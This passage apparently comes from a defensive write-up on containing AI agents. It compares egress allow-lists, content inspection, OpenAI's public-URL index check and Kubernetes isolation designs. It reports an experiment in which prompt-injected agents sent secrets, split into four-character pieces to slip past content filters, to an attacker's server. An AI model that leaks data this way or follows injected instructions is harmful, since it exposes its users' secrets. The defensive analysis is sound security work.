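The great advantage of an allow-list is that it works without interpreting the data. It treats a secret the same way whether the secret is in plain text, in an unfamiliar encoding, or split into pieces. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, each piece was only four characters long, so a search for the whole secret would have missed it. Splitting made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 185 of 240 runs when the secret was split, compared with 238 of 240 when it was whole. A more capable model would probably handle the pieces better, which would be a problem for a content filter but would make no difference to an allow-list.

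An allow-list's mistakes also tend to be more visible than a classifier's, which may miss a leak without any sign. If the list omits a domain that the agent needs, the task fails and somebody can correct the list. An approval that is too broad is harder to notice, however, because it causes no errors.

Content-based controls are necessary because agents do much of their legitimate work on shared services. A developer who wants an agent to push code to GitHub has to approve github.com. A malicious upload may then use the same domain, port and program as the intended one, differing only in the account, path and data.

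Inspecting the contents of a request can also help a person decide whether to approve it. OpenAI checks whether a request would send information from a conversation to a third party. If it would, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. A prompt that shows the contents of an .env file is much harder to approve by mistake than one that shows only docs.example.com.

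Part of OpenAI's method doesn't require judging the content. An independent crawler, without access to any user's conversations, records public web addresses in an index. An agent can load an address automatically if that exact address is already in the index. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user receives a warning. OpenAI reasons that an address containing a user's secret is very unlikely to have been on the public web beforehand. It prefers this method to a strict list of sites, which it thinks would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

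OpenAI claims only that the index check prevents quiet leaks through the address. The check does not cover files that an agent uploads or make a page's content trustworthy. For a coding agent, it would also have to cover commands such as curl, which means decrypting their traffic at a proxy. Many of those commands call APIs at addresses that no crawler would have recorded, so the check suits agents that mostly read the web.

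### Which control should act first

The allow-list should act first, because it can refuse a connection before the agent sends any content. The content-based control then has less traffic to decrypt and check, and raises fewer false alarms.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends much the same order for agents on Kubernetes. Before any inspection or approval, its design denies all traffic except DNS, an internal gateway for the agent's tools and a short list of outside names, often just the model's address. The paper presents a design without measurements, so it does not show how many leaks this would stop.

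For small teams that can't run every control, the best place to start is a short allow-list of exact domain names, followed by removing credentials from the sandbox. They could then add inspection for the few destinations that accept uploads, and quotas if the agent handles large collections of data.

Some agents need to visit too many sites for a short list to work. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* offers another way to protect them. It starts from the idea, which it credits to the developer Simon Willison and to Meta, that serious harm usually requires a single session to combine untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with the outside or change something. An operator who cannot restrict the network can remove the sensitive data instead. A research agent could browse freely in a sandbox without source code or keys, then hand its notes to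 a coding agent that can reach only two or three domains. The coding agent would need its short list even though it never opens a web page, because the notes might still contain injected instructions.
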